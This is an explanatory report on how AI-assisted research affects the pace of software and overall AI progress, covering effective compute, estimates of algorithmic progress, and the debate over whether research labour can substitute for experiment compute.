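# The speed of AI progress and the speed of software progress: how they differ and where compute limits each

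## The two speeds and the three places where compute enters

AI systems improve from one generation to the next because developers train new models with more computing power and get more capability out of each unit of that power through better algorithms, data and training methods. More computing power takes chips, electricity and money, while better software takes research, part of which AI systems now do. Forecasters, companies and governments therefore ask how much AI speeds up its own development, and the published answers differ enormously. Some of the spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people use "speed" to mean how fast an engineer writes code, how fast a research staff works, how fast AI software improves or how fast AI as a whole advances. A company could truthfully report in the same month that AI had made its coding eight times as fast and its overall AI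 progress one and a half times as fast.

### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of computing operations a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* as a fall in the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the kind behind today's language models, was software progress. So was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Better training data also counts, so the essay calls the common name "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer.

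Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the definition into a quantity. Their software efficiency, *A*, is the inverse of the training compute required for a fixed level of capability: if a developer needs only a quarter of last year's compute for the same result, *A* has risen fourfold. Multiplying *A* by training compute, *T*, gives effective compute:

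*E = A × T*

Suppose a lab trains one model with ten times its previous compute on its old software, and another with its previous compute on software that is ten times as efficient. The two models have the same effective compute and, on this account, the same capability.

Since effective compute is a product, its growth is easiest to handle in logarithms, where the two contributions add: ln *E* = ln *A* + ln *T*. Logarithms also suit the data, because capability has risen roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's work a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each increase in compute by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The ECI merges many benchmark results into one score. At that slope, a tenfold increase in compute brings about 15 points (own arithmetic).

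This definition simplifies in three ways. Some innovations help large training runs more than small ones, so part of what looks like software progress appears only because training compute grew, as Epoch AI points out. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, lets a model reach a known capability with less compute but doesn't make new capabilities possible. And Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) objects to counting purchased data or large numbers of hand-built training tasks as algorithmic progress. A lab accumulates these by spending money, much as it accumulates chips, and they don't multiply training compute as a better algorithm does.

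### From faster software to faster progress

Let software efficiency grow at the rate *g<sub>A</sub>* and training compute at the rate *g<sub>T</sub>*, both in logarithms. The software share, *s*, is the part of the growth of effective compute that comes from software:

*s = g<sub>A</sub> / (g<sub>A</sub> + g<sub>T</sub>)*

The forecasting notes *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), for example, put software growth at 6.3x a year and compute growth at 4.5x. The logarithms are 1.84 and 1.50, and *s* comes to 55%. (Estimates of *s* run from as little as 5% to about two thirds.)

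Now suppose that AI makes software efficiency grow *m* times as fast while training compute goes on growing at its old rate. Effective compute then grows at *m·g<sub>A</sub> + g<sub>T</sub>*. Dividing by the old rate gives the speedup of AI progress as a whole:

*total progress speedup = (m·g<sub>A</sub> + g<sub>T</sub>) / (g<sub>A</sub> + g<sub>T</sub>) = s·m + (1 − s)*

Suppose training compute and software efficiency each grow 4x a year, so that effective compute grows 16x and *s* is one half. These figures are close to Redwood Research's May 2025 estimate, which combined 4.5x for software with 3.5x for compute to get about 16x. If software progress doubles in speed, a 4x gain takes six months instead of a year, and software efficiency grows 4 × 4 = 16x a year. With training compute still growing 4x, effective compute grows 64x a year. The total speedup is ln 64 / ln 16 = 1.5, which matches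 the formula's ½ · 2 + ½. Progress that used to take a year now takes eight months. On the ECI slope above, the lab would gain 27 points a year instead of 18 (own arithmetic).

Because capability follows the logarithm, going from 16x a year to 64x makes progress 1.5 times as fast, not four times. For the same reason, doubling the pace of software means going from 4x a year to 16x, not 8x. Going to 8x would be a software speedup of only 1.5 and a total speedup of 1.25 (own arithmetic, with the same starting values).

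In this formula, training compute dilutes the effect of a software speedup on total progress but does not cap it. To double the pace of total progress, software must run three times as fast if *s* is one half, or 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two thirds. A tenfold software speedup with *s* at one half would make total progress 5.5 times as fast. The formula takes *m* as given, so it does not address whether software could reach such a pace without more compute.

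It also takes the growth of training compute as given. If that growth changes by a factor *k*, the second term becomes (1 − *s*)·*k*. A shortage of chips or capital would push *k* below one. Better models can push it above one by bringing in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop separately from the effect of AI on research.

### Four numbers that go by the same name

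Most evidence about how much AI helps research comes from the people who do the research, so it is only indirect evidence about total progress. The speedup of labour and the speedup of software progress are two intermediate quantities between an engineer's faster coding and faster AI progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the clearest definition of a labour speedup. (Mythos is one of Anthropic's Claude models.) A company's serial labour speedup is the number *X* at which it would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and losing all of it but having employees who do everything *X* times faster, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Its parallel labour speedup is the factor by which its staff would have to grow, with people of similar skill and knowledge, to make up for the loss of AI.

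A parallel speedup of four increases progress much less than a serial speedup of four, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, and some steps must wait for others. Economists often express this loss as an exponent below one on the number of researchers. With an exponent of 0.7, quadrupling the staff is equivalent to a serial speedup of about 2.6, and matching a serial speedup of four takes about seven times the staff (own arithmetic; 0.7 is an assumption). Other measures are even harder to convert into a serial speedup. The share of code that AI writes, for instance, has no fixed relation to either speedup, and having AI do 90% of the work increases progress much less than having staff who work ten times as fast.

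The coding speedup is usually larger than the labour speedup because coding is only part of the job. If a researcher spends half of a 16-hour task on code and coding becomes eight times as fast, the eight hours of coding shrink to one and the other eight stay the same. The task then takes nine hours, a speedup of 1.8 (own arithmetic). People also change what they do when coding gets faster, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, allows for this (Kwa, 2026). He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of research time before AI, and AI speeds up nothing else, his basic model gives a serial speedup of √8, or 2.83. A 1.3x speedup on the remaining work would raise that to 3.22.

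A speedup also overstates the gain in value when people spend the saved time on things that were hardly worth doing. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

The next part of the speedup is lost between labour and software because researchers depend on experiments. A researcher who thinks four times as fast still waits for the same chips to finish the same test runs. Redwood Research represents this with a rule of thumb in which the speed of software research equals the serial labour speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in experiment compute to the power 0.45. If labour speed and experiment compute both quadruple, research goes four times as fast, but if only labour speed does, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The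 exponents are guesses. Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and with experiment compute unchanged, these would make research 2.6 or 1.5 times as fast for the same fourfold labour speedup (own arithmetic). It is disputed whether any rule of this form holds for very large speedups.

The last step converts a software speedup *m* into a total speedup using the formula *s·m* + (1 − *s*), where *s* is software's share of total progress. Redwood Research sets *s* at two thirds, so a software speedup of 2.15 becomes a total speedup of about 1.75. Under the same assumptions, doubling the rate of total progress would take a serial labour speedup of about 5.3.

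| Quantity | Starting from 8x code, after Kwa | Starting from 4x labour, after Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 | – |
| Serial labour speedup | 2.83 | 4 |
| Software progress speedup | 1.77 | 2.15 |
| Total progress speedup | 1.5 (own arithmetic, *s* = ⅔) | 1.75 |

The shrinkage is usual but not guaranteed. AI might help more with experiment design than with code, or a company might buy more experiment compute as its staff speeds up. In either case, the numbers would fall more slowly along the chain, or even rise.

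Two figures for Anthropic, both quoted on the LessWrong page of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, show the size of the gap in practice. The median staff estimate of the productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 was 100%, or a factor of two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast released on February 13, 2026 that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up". If he meant total progress, then using Redwood Research's constants, his figure corresponds to a serial labour speedup of roughly 1.45 to 1.6 (own arithmetic). That is still below the median staff estimate, but it removes much of the apparent conflict.

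### Training, experiments and AI researchers

Compute has come up twice so far, and it has one more role. Cunningham and colleagues treat the three as separate inputs.

Training compute is used to produce the model itself. It is one of the two factors of effective compute, so its growth adds directly to total progress, through the term 1 − *s*, regardless of what happens in research.

Labs use experiment compute to find better software, so it acts on *m*. They need a lot of it because ideas behave differently at different scales. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other ideas help only in larger models. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have achieved little, so small-scale tests could not have shown how useful the technique was. Cunningham and colleagues cite an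 estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

Inference compute runs models after training, including the agents that write code and carry out research. It determines how many of these agents a lab can run and how long each can work on a problem, so it affects the labour side of *m*. Until recently, labs used little compute this way. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The current share is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what labs spend on inference for research.

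Keeping the three apart matters because "compute is the bottleneck" can mean different things. A lab with too few chips for experiments may have agents that generate ideas faster than it can test them, while a lab short of inference compute has good models but cannot run enough of them. In a research note published in July (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors list limits on training, experiments and inference among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

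The three uses also compete for chips. A company that moves chips from its next training run to its agents may raise *m* but slow the growth of training compute, which would change the term 1 − *s*. Software and training compute are also not fully independent, because some innovations help only at scale. The formula is therefore most reliable for moderate changes over a year or two in which training runs keep growing roughly on trend.

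### Faster than what, and for how long

The labour speedups above are counterfactual, meaning they compare research today with AI to research today without it. Nobody can observe today's research without AI, so these estimates rely on surveys, interviews or models. An observed speedup compares today's progress with progress in an earlier period. Researchers can measure it using benchmark scores, but they can't identify its cause from the scores alone.

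Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can cause such an acceleration even if AI played no part in discovering the method, and so can more staff or more chips. The AI-attributable speedup is the part that these other causes don't explain.

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, reports both an observed speedup in model progress and a counterfactual speedup in individual employees' work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. METR had to estimate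 separately how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and put it at around 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

An observed speedup can also be smaller than the counterfactual one, because AI may already have been helping in the earlier period. Amodei put the effect at 15–20% in February 2026 and perhaps 5% six months earlier. If those figures are right and everything else was equal, progress became only 10% to 14% faster over the six months (own arithmetic).

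Redwood Research's conversion from labour to software concerns progress at a given moment and deliberately leaves aside diminishing returns, which matter a good deal over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has required ever more research effort, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. For AI they assume, as a rough calibration, that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year. On those numbers, rapidly growing effort produced a constant pace of software progress, and a one-time boost to effort speeds it up only temporarily.

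If AI assistance doubled the pace of software progress overnight and then stopped improving, while staff and compute kept growing as before, the pace would fall to 1.2 times the old one after a year and 1.06 times after two. The lab would stay about seven and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. These figures are this report's own arithmetic, using the same calibration and assuming that a lab with twice the effort finds improvements twice as fast at any given moment.

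Research effort has to grow faster than it used to in order to maintain the higher speed, either through more people and chips or through AI that keeps getting more useful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself without growth in the other inputs. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they see signs that it is rising.

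## How much of past progress came from software: the estimates of Epoch AI and MIT

Nobody can measure the software share *s* directly. Researchers can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, but they have to infer software efficiency. They estimate how much improvement the additional compute should have brought by itself and credit the rest to software, a method Cunningham and colleagues compare to the way economists infer productivity growth. The result depends heavily on which capability researchers track and how much improvement they assume compute would have brought alone.

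### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Many later forecasts rely on an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper gathers results for more than 400 models on three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had enough information to use: a publication date, the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), the size of the training text and a score for how well the model predicts the next word.

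They then fitted a scaling law, a formula in which the prediction error, or loss *L*, falls as the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D* grow. Better software enters as if it enlarged both:

*L = a / (N·e<sup>nt</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + b / (D·e<sup>dt</sup>)<sup>β</sup>*

In this formula, *t* is time in years, *n* and *d* are the rates at which better software increases the effective number of parameters and amount of data, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so software efficiency grows at the rate *n* + *d*, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (*n* + *d*) years. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the law by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.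 At that rate, software efficiency grows about 2.7x a year, which later writers usually round to 3x.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a software gain of about 22,000x, though no models in the data directly show a gain that large. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. On these figures, software accounts for 42% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale (own arithmetic).

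The better-known range of 5–40% comes from a different calculation with the same fitted law. Ho and colleagues compared pairs of older and newer models and estimated how much of the drop in predicted error came from more parameters, more text and algorithms that use each better. The answer depends on the order of the changes, because a better algorithm removes less error from a model that is already large. They therefore used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, 11% between that LSTM and GPT-3, and 5% between an early transformer and GPT-2.

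Developers began to scale up compute much faster around 2018, so software's share of progress would have fallen in the later pairs even if algorithms had kept improving at the same pace. The paper found no clear slowdown in software progress after the transformer. Anson Ho, its first author, has since said that the decline in the share is not robust. In 2025 he informally estimated software's share at about 50%, apparently because the paper had left out everything developers do to a model after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns from a large body of text.

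The figure of about 35% on Epoch AI's website comes from the same line of research. Epoch AI's page on *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the contribution of algorithms at roughly half that of compute, or about a third of the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also still takes its software figure, 2–6x a year, from a 2024 study, and gives it alongside growth in training compute of about 5x a year. Those rates imply a software share of progress between 30% and 53% (own arithmetic).

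The fitted law also assumes that every lab has equally good software at any given date, which is false, as Ho conceded in his 2026 review for Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as low as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

### Estimates that include post-training, and estimates of catching up

Next-word prediction is a poor measure of what people now want from AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in May 2025 that reinforcement learning, better data mixes and better inference code can make a model much more useful without lowering its loss. His estimate of 4.5x a year for software progress therefore refers to tasks such as autonomous programming. He thought that progress on loss alone had probably fallen somewhat below 3x a year. His estimate of 3.5x a year for growth in training compute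 is lower than the 4.5x that Epoch AI reported. It matches spending growth of 2.6x a year multiplied by a yearly gain of 1.35x in computation per dollar.

Those two rates put software's share of progress at 55% (own arithmetic). Greenblatt later uses a share of two thirds to convert a labour speedup into a total speedup. That share requires faster software progress, with efficiency growing about 12x a year if compute grows 3.5x a year (own arithmetic). He also claims that a new system trained with only GPT-4's compute, but with the methods of 2025, would not be much worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. This favours a high share because it compares new and old software at the same compute, but it is a judgement, as nobody had published such an experiment.

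The highest estimates instead measure how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability with less compute once someone has reached it. Aaron Scher estimated this in 2025 for models released from 2023 on. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, he picked out the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in required compute per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Epoch AI's review gives his overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

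Trend lines like these rest on a handful of points and sometimes give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million times, per year. The gap between the two models was so large because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level of performance.

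Even a perfect catch-up estimate would not measure *s*, because followers have help that a frontier lab lacks. A follower can distil a stronger model, train on its output, or copy a method known to work, and the compute behind the stronger model isn't counted in the follower's total. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how fast a dangerous capability spreads, but they probably overstate how fast software advances the frontier.

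In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and a different group of colleagues tried to measure something closer to overall progress. They put models on a common capability scale, estimated how much additional compute raises capability, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to software. Their main estimate of software progress was 6x a year, with intervals from 2x to 50x across model families. As a direct check, they looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave about 10x a year, with individual estimates from 2x to 400x.

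The MIT study *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. It separated the effect of compute from improvements shared across the field, lasting differences between developers and the peculiarities of single models. At the frontier, it attributed 80–90% of performance to compute. However, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed and rather low score fell by a factor of 50, and by a factor of close to 8,000 when smaller developers are included.

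The frontier result depends a good deal on the two models it compares, so it is weaker evidence for a small software share than it looks. The study estimates that compute grew nearly 5,000x between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in under two years. At 5x a year, compute would have grown about 13x over those 19 months (own arithmetic). GPT-4, which was already out when Meta released Llama 2, would have been a much higher starting point. Mertens and colleagues estimate shared algorithmic progress at 7.5x over their window, or very roughly 3x to 4x a year. Compared with ordinary compute growth of 5x a year, this gives a software share of 40–45%, even without the developers' private techniques (own arithmetic). The window also ends before labs had put much compute into reasoning training. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller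 model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### Taking the 22,000x apart

All these estimates infer software progress from finished models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), also at MIT, instead tested the innovations themselves to find out which ones account for the 22,000x gain estimated by Ho and colleagues.

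The group ran ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Using a small transformer, the group varied the activation function, the way the model encodes word positions, the normalization of its internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer, which is the rule for updating the weights. For each change, it measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

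The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7x over the LSTM, but the researchers got only 7.9x when they made all the changes together. They then multiplied this by published estimates for three things they had not tested: better datasets (3x), better ways of splitting text into units (1.6x) and mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each word (2x). The result was 76x, and 22,000x is 290 times larger.

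Small improvements could not explain the missing factor, so the group tested whether the compute saved by an innovation depends on the size of the training run. It trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared how fast their loss fell as compute grew. The transformer's loss fell faster. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the gap is about 77x. The group then trained a "retro" transformer without most of the components introduced after 2017. Its loss curve was almost parallel to the modern transformer's, so those later changes save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

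A second innovation whose benefits grow with scale is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. The rule they took from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 favoured larger models. In their 2022 Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small runs but diverge as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published scaling laws rather than by experiment.

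At a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the pieces combine as follows:

| Innovation | Gain in compute efficiency | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352x | Yes |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | Yes |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6x | No, by assumption |
| Total | about 3,360x | |

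On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone for 72%. The annual rate is 2.1x. Many discussions still quote 91% and 2.23x from the paper's first version, which extrapolated to larger training runs. The 22,000x figure is 6.5 times this total, and better data, tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the difference.

The weak point of the 352x estimate is that it extends a fitted curve across about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM runs stayed below 10<sup>17</sup> operations. When the researchers made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gains, but the multipliers changed. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at large scale than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The work stops at 2023 and doesn't cover reasoning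 models or other post-training.

Other evidence supports this. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reports that in tests on a smaller version of GPT-2, combining three innovations that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Published estimates of the transformer's gain at large scale are much higher, at 10–50x. The gain from mixture-of-experts may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate it at 7x and 20x for large runs, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

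### Software gains that need more compute

Scale-dependent innovations undermine the division of effective compute into *A* and *T*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing for seven years, but keep building larger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, the usual method shows a further tenfold gain in software efficiency, or nearly 40% a year (own arithmetic), even though no algorithm has improved since the switch.

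The result also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues get two different but correct rates of software progress for the same series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so software progress measured from that starting point is zero.

To see what this does to *s*, let software efficiency depend on training compute as well as on research. Effective compute then grows at

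*g<sub>R</sub> + ε·g<sub>T</sub> + g<sub>T</sub>*

where *g<sub>R</sub>* is the software growth that would occur at constant training compute, and *ε* is the percentage by which software efficiency rises when training compute rises by 1%. The usual estimates count the middle term as software. But it disappears when training compute stops growing, and faster research does not speed it up.

Forethought's figures, which use the first version of the MIT paper, give an idea of the size of this term. Between 2017 and 2025, the measured software gain was 21,400x with training compute growing as it did, but 155x for runs held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Required compute halved about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second. If training compute grew 4.1x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, software's share of progress over those years was 47%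 by the conventional measure. The gains available at constant compute made up 24% (own arithmetic).

The lower figure needs qualification. Almost all of the 155x still comes from the transformer, a single discovery that may have no successor of the same size. But 10<sup>18</sup> operations is tiny by current standards. A lab that found a comparable innovation today would have enough compute to get most of its benefit at once, and Forethought argues that larger scales may allow kinds of improvement that past research could not have found. Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Past data do not settle which case is closer to the 2026 frontier.

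Some of the progress credited to compute also required changes in software. Many changes to model design save little compute in a small experiment but keep a very large training run from breaking down or running out of memory. Without them, developers could not have used the additional chips.

### Better data

Scale-dependence and data are the two reasons to doubt that "algorithmic progress" consists of a steady flow of new algorithms. Epoch AI's review compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If software efficiency had grown 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different.

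Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), attributes most of the gain to better training data. Llama 2 trained largely on web pages with little filtering, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from training data that better matches the benchmarks.

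Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared the gains from newer data and newer training recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a representative public recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10<sup>19</sup> operations, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years (own arithmetic), well below the product of the two separate factors. Filtering probably matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text, so the ratio between data and recipe gains may not hold for frontier models. The runs were also too small to show much of the benefit of innovations that work better at larger scale.

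Whether better data should count as software progress depends on how labs obtain it. If they pay people to write examples and build training tasks, faster researchers won't get them much more of it, and Redwood Research's objection to counting it applies. If they find better filters by experiment, AI researchers could speed up the work considerably. Patel and Han report that Greenblatt thinks many past improvements to pre-training data came from this kind of experimentation.

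Ho thinks that data quality and scale-dependence both matter, but that neither fully explains the measured rates. In the year before his review, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. His best guess, including post-training, was software growth of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

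### The range of *s* and its effect on the total

The table shows the software share implied by each of the main estimates, assuming training compute grows 4.5x a year in every case (own arithmetic). Using the same rate makes the estimates comparable, although they cover different periods.

| Estimate | What it measures | Software gain per year | Implied *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small pre-training runs | 1.57x | 23% |
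| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed loss, pre-training, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1x | 33% |
| Ho and colleagues | Fixed loss, pre-training | 2.7x | 40% |
| Redwood Research, May 2025 | Useful tasks, all methods, by judgement | 4.5x | 50% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks, mostly pre-training compute | 6x | 54% |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, by judgement | 10x (2–50x) | 60% (32–72%) |
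| Scher | Catching up with an existing capability | 16–60x | 65–73% |

The share is calculated from logarithms, so it varies much less than the annual gains do. The estimates in the lower rows are closer to current practice because they include at least some post-training, but they rely more on judgement and on benchmarks that developers train for. If a forecast assumes that training compute stays on trend, a share between one half and two thirds seems the most defensible, and 35% is a reasonable low case.

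If software progress runs three times as fast, total progress runs 1.7 times as fast when software's share of progress is 0.35, 2.0 times at 0.5 and 2.3 times at 0.67 (own arithmetic). A year's worth of progress then takes about seven, six or five months, respectively. With the 24% share for gains available at constant compute, and everything else growing as before, the total speedup is only about 1.5. The choice of share hardly matters for small software speedups. If software progress runs 1.2 times as fast, the total speedup is 1.07 at a share of 0.35 and 1.13 at 0.67.

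## Whether more research labour can make up for limited compute: the dispute of 2025

The formula for total progress treats the software speedup *m* as given, but speeding up software progress requires compute for experiments as well as research labour. AI agents could multiply a lab's research labour much faster than the lab can add chips. How much faster software would then improve depends on how well labour can replace experiment compute, and the answers published in 2025 ranged from not at all to very well.

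### Research output as a function of labour and compute

Economists would write the pace of software progress, *Y*, as a function of research labour, *L*, and experiment compute, *K*. If all three equal 1 at today's level, *Y* is the software speedup *m*. A Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the two inputs:

*Y = K<sup>α</sup> · L<sup>1−α</sup>*

If experiment compute grows by 1%, research speeds up by *α*%, where *α* is the weight on compute. Under this function, ten times the labour always multiplies the pace of research by the same factor, however few chips each researcher has, so labour alone can raise the pace without limit. Redwood Research's rule of thumb, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, has this form.

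A function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) adds the inputs after raising each to a power *ρ*:

*Y = [α·K<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)·L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)*

The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use about *σ*% more compute per employee. As *ρ* approaches zero, *σ* approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Economists call the inputs substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, *ρ* is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace levels off at *α*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. When *σ* is 0, the pace depends only on the scarcer input, and adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing.

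The table shows the software speedup from more labour with experiment compute fixed and equal weights on the two inputs (own arithmetic).

| Elasticity | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | none |
| *σ* = 0.83 (*ρ* = −0.2) | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| *σ* = 0.71 (*ρ* = −0.4) | 2.4x | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| *σ* = 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |

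For modest gains in labour, the exact value of *σ* matters little unless it is close to zero. Quadrupling labour speeds up software progress 2.0x under Cobb-Douglas and 1.8x at *ρ* = −0.4. The two formulas diverge when AI multiplies labour a hundredfold or more, as it might if it fully automated research. If software accounts for two thirds of total progress and training compute keeps growing on trend, a software ceiling of 5.7x limits total progress to about 4.1 times its old speed (own arithmetic).

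### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI had first studied the question with a model in which labour was the only input to research. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it warned that the model could overstate the case for runaway software progress, since hardware and software had historically improved at similar rates. Faster hardware may have let researchers test ideas they previously could not.

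Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reports that, among the software fields Epoch AI had compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at about 3–4x a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well labour could replace them. To estimate that, Epoch AI used a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that with an elasticity this low, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also pointed out that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic acceleration.

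An elasticity of exactly 0.7 gives a ceiling of 5.0x, and rounding *ρ* to −0.4 gives the 5.7x in the table. This ceiling limits the pace of progress but not how far progress goes. If software efficiency normally grows 4x a year, a lab running at 5.7 times that pace would gain a factor of about 2,500 in a year (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's conclusion therefore also requires that the difficulty of finding new ideas rise fast enough to bring the pace back down. Epoch AI conceded that it knew of no good estimate of *σ* for AI research and could not rule out a value of 1 or more.

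### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought responded in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that estimates of *ρ* for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between roughly 2x and 100x. He doubted that any of these estimates applied to AI research.

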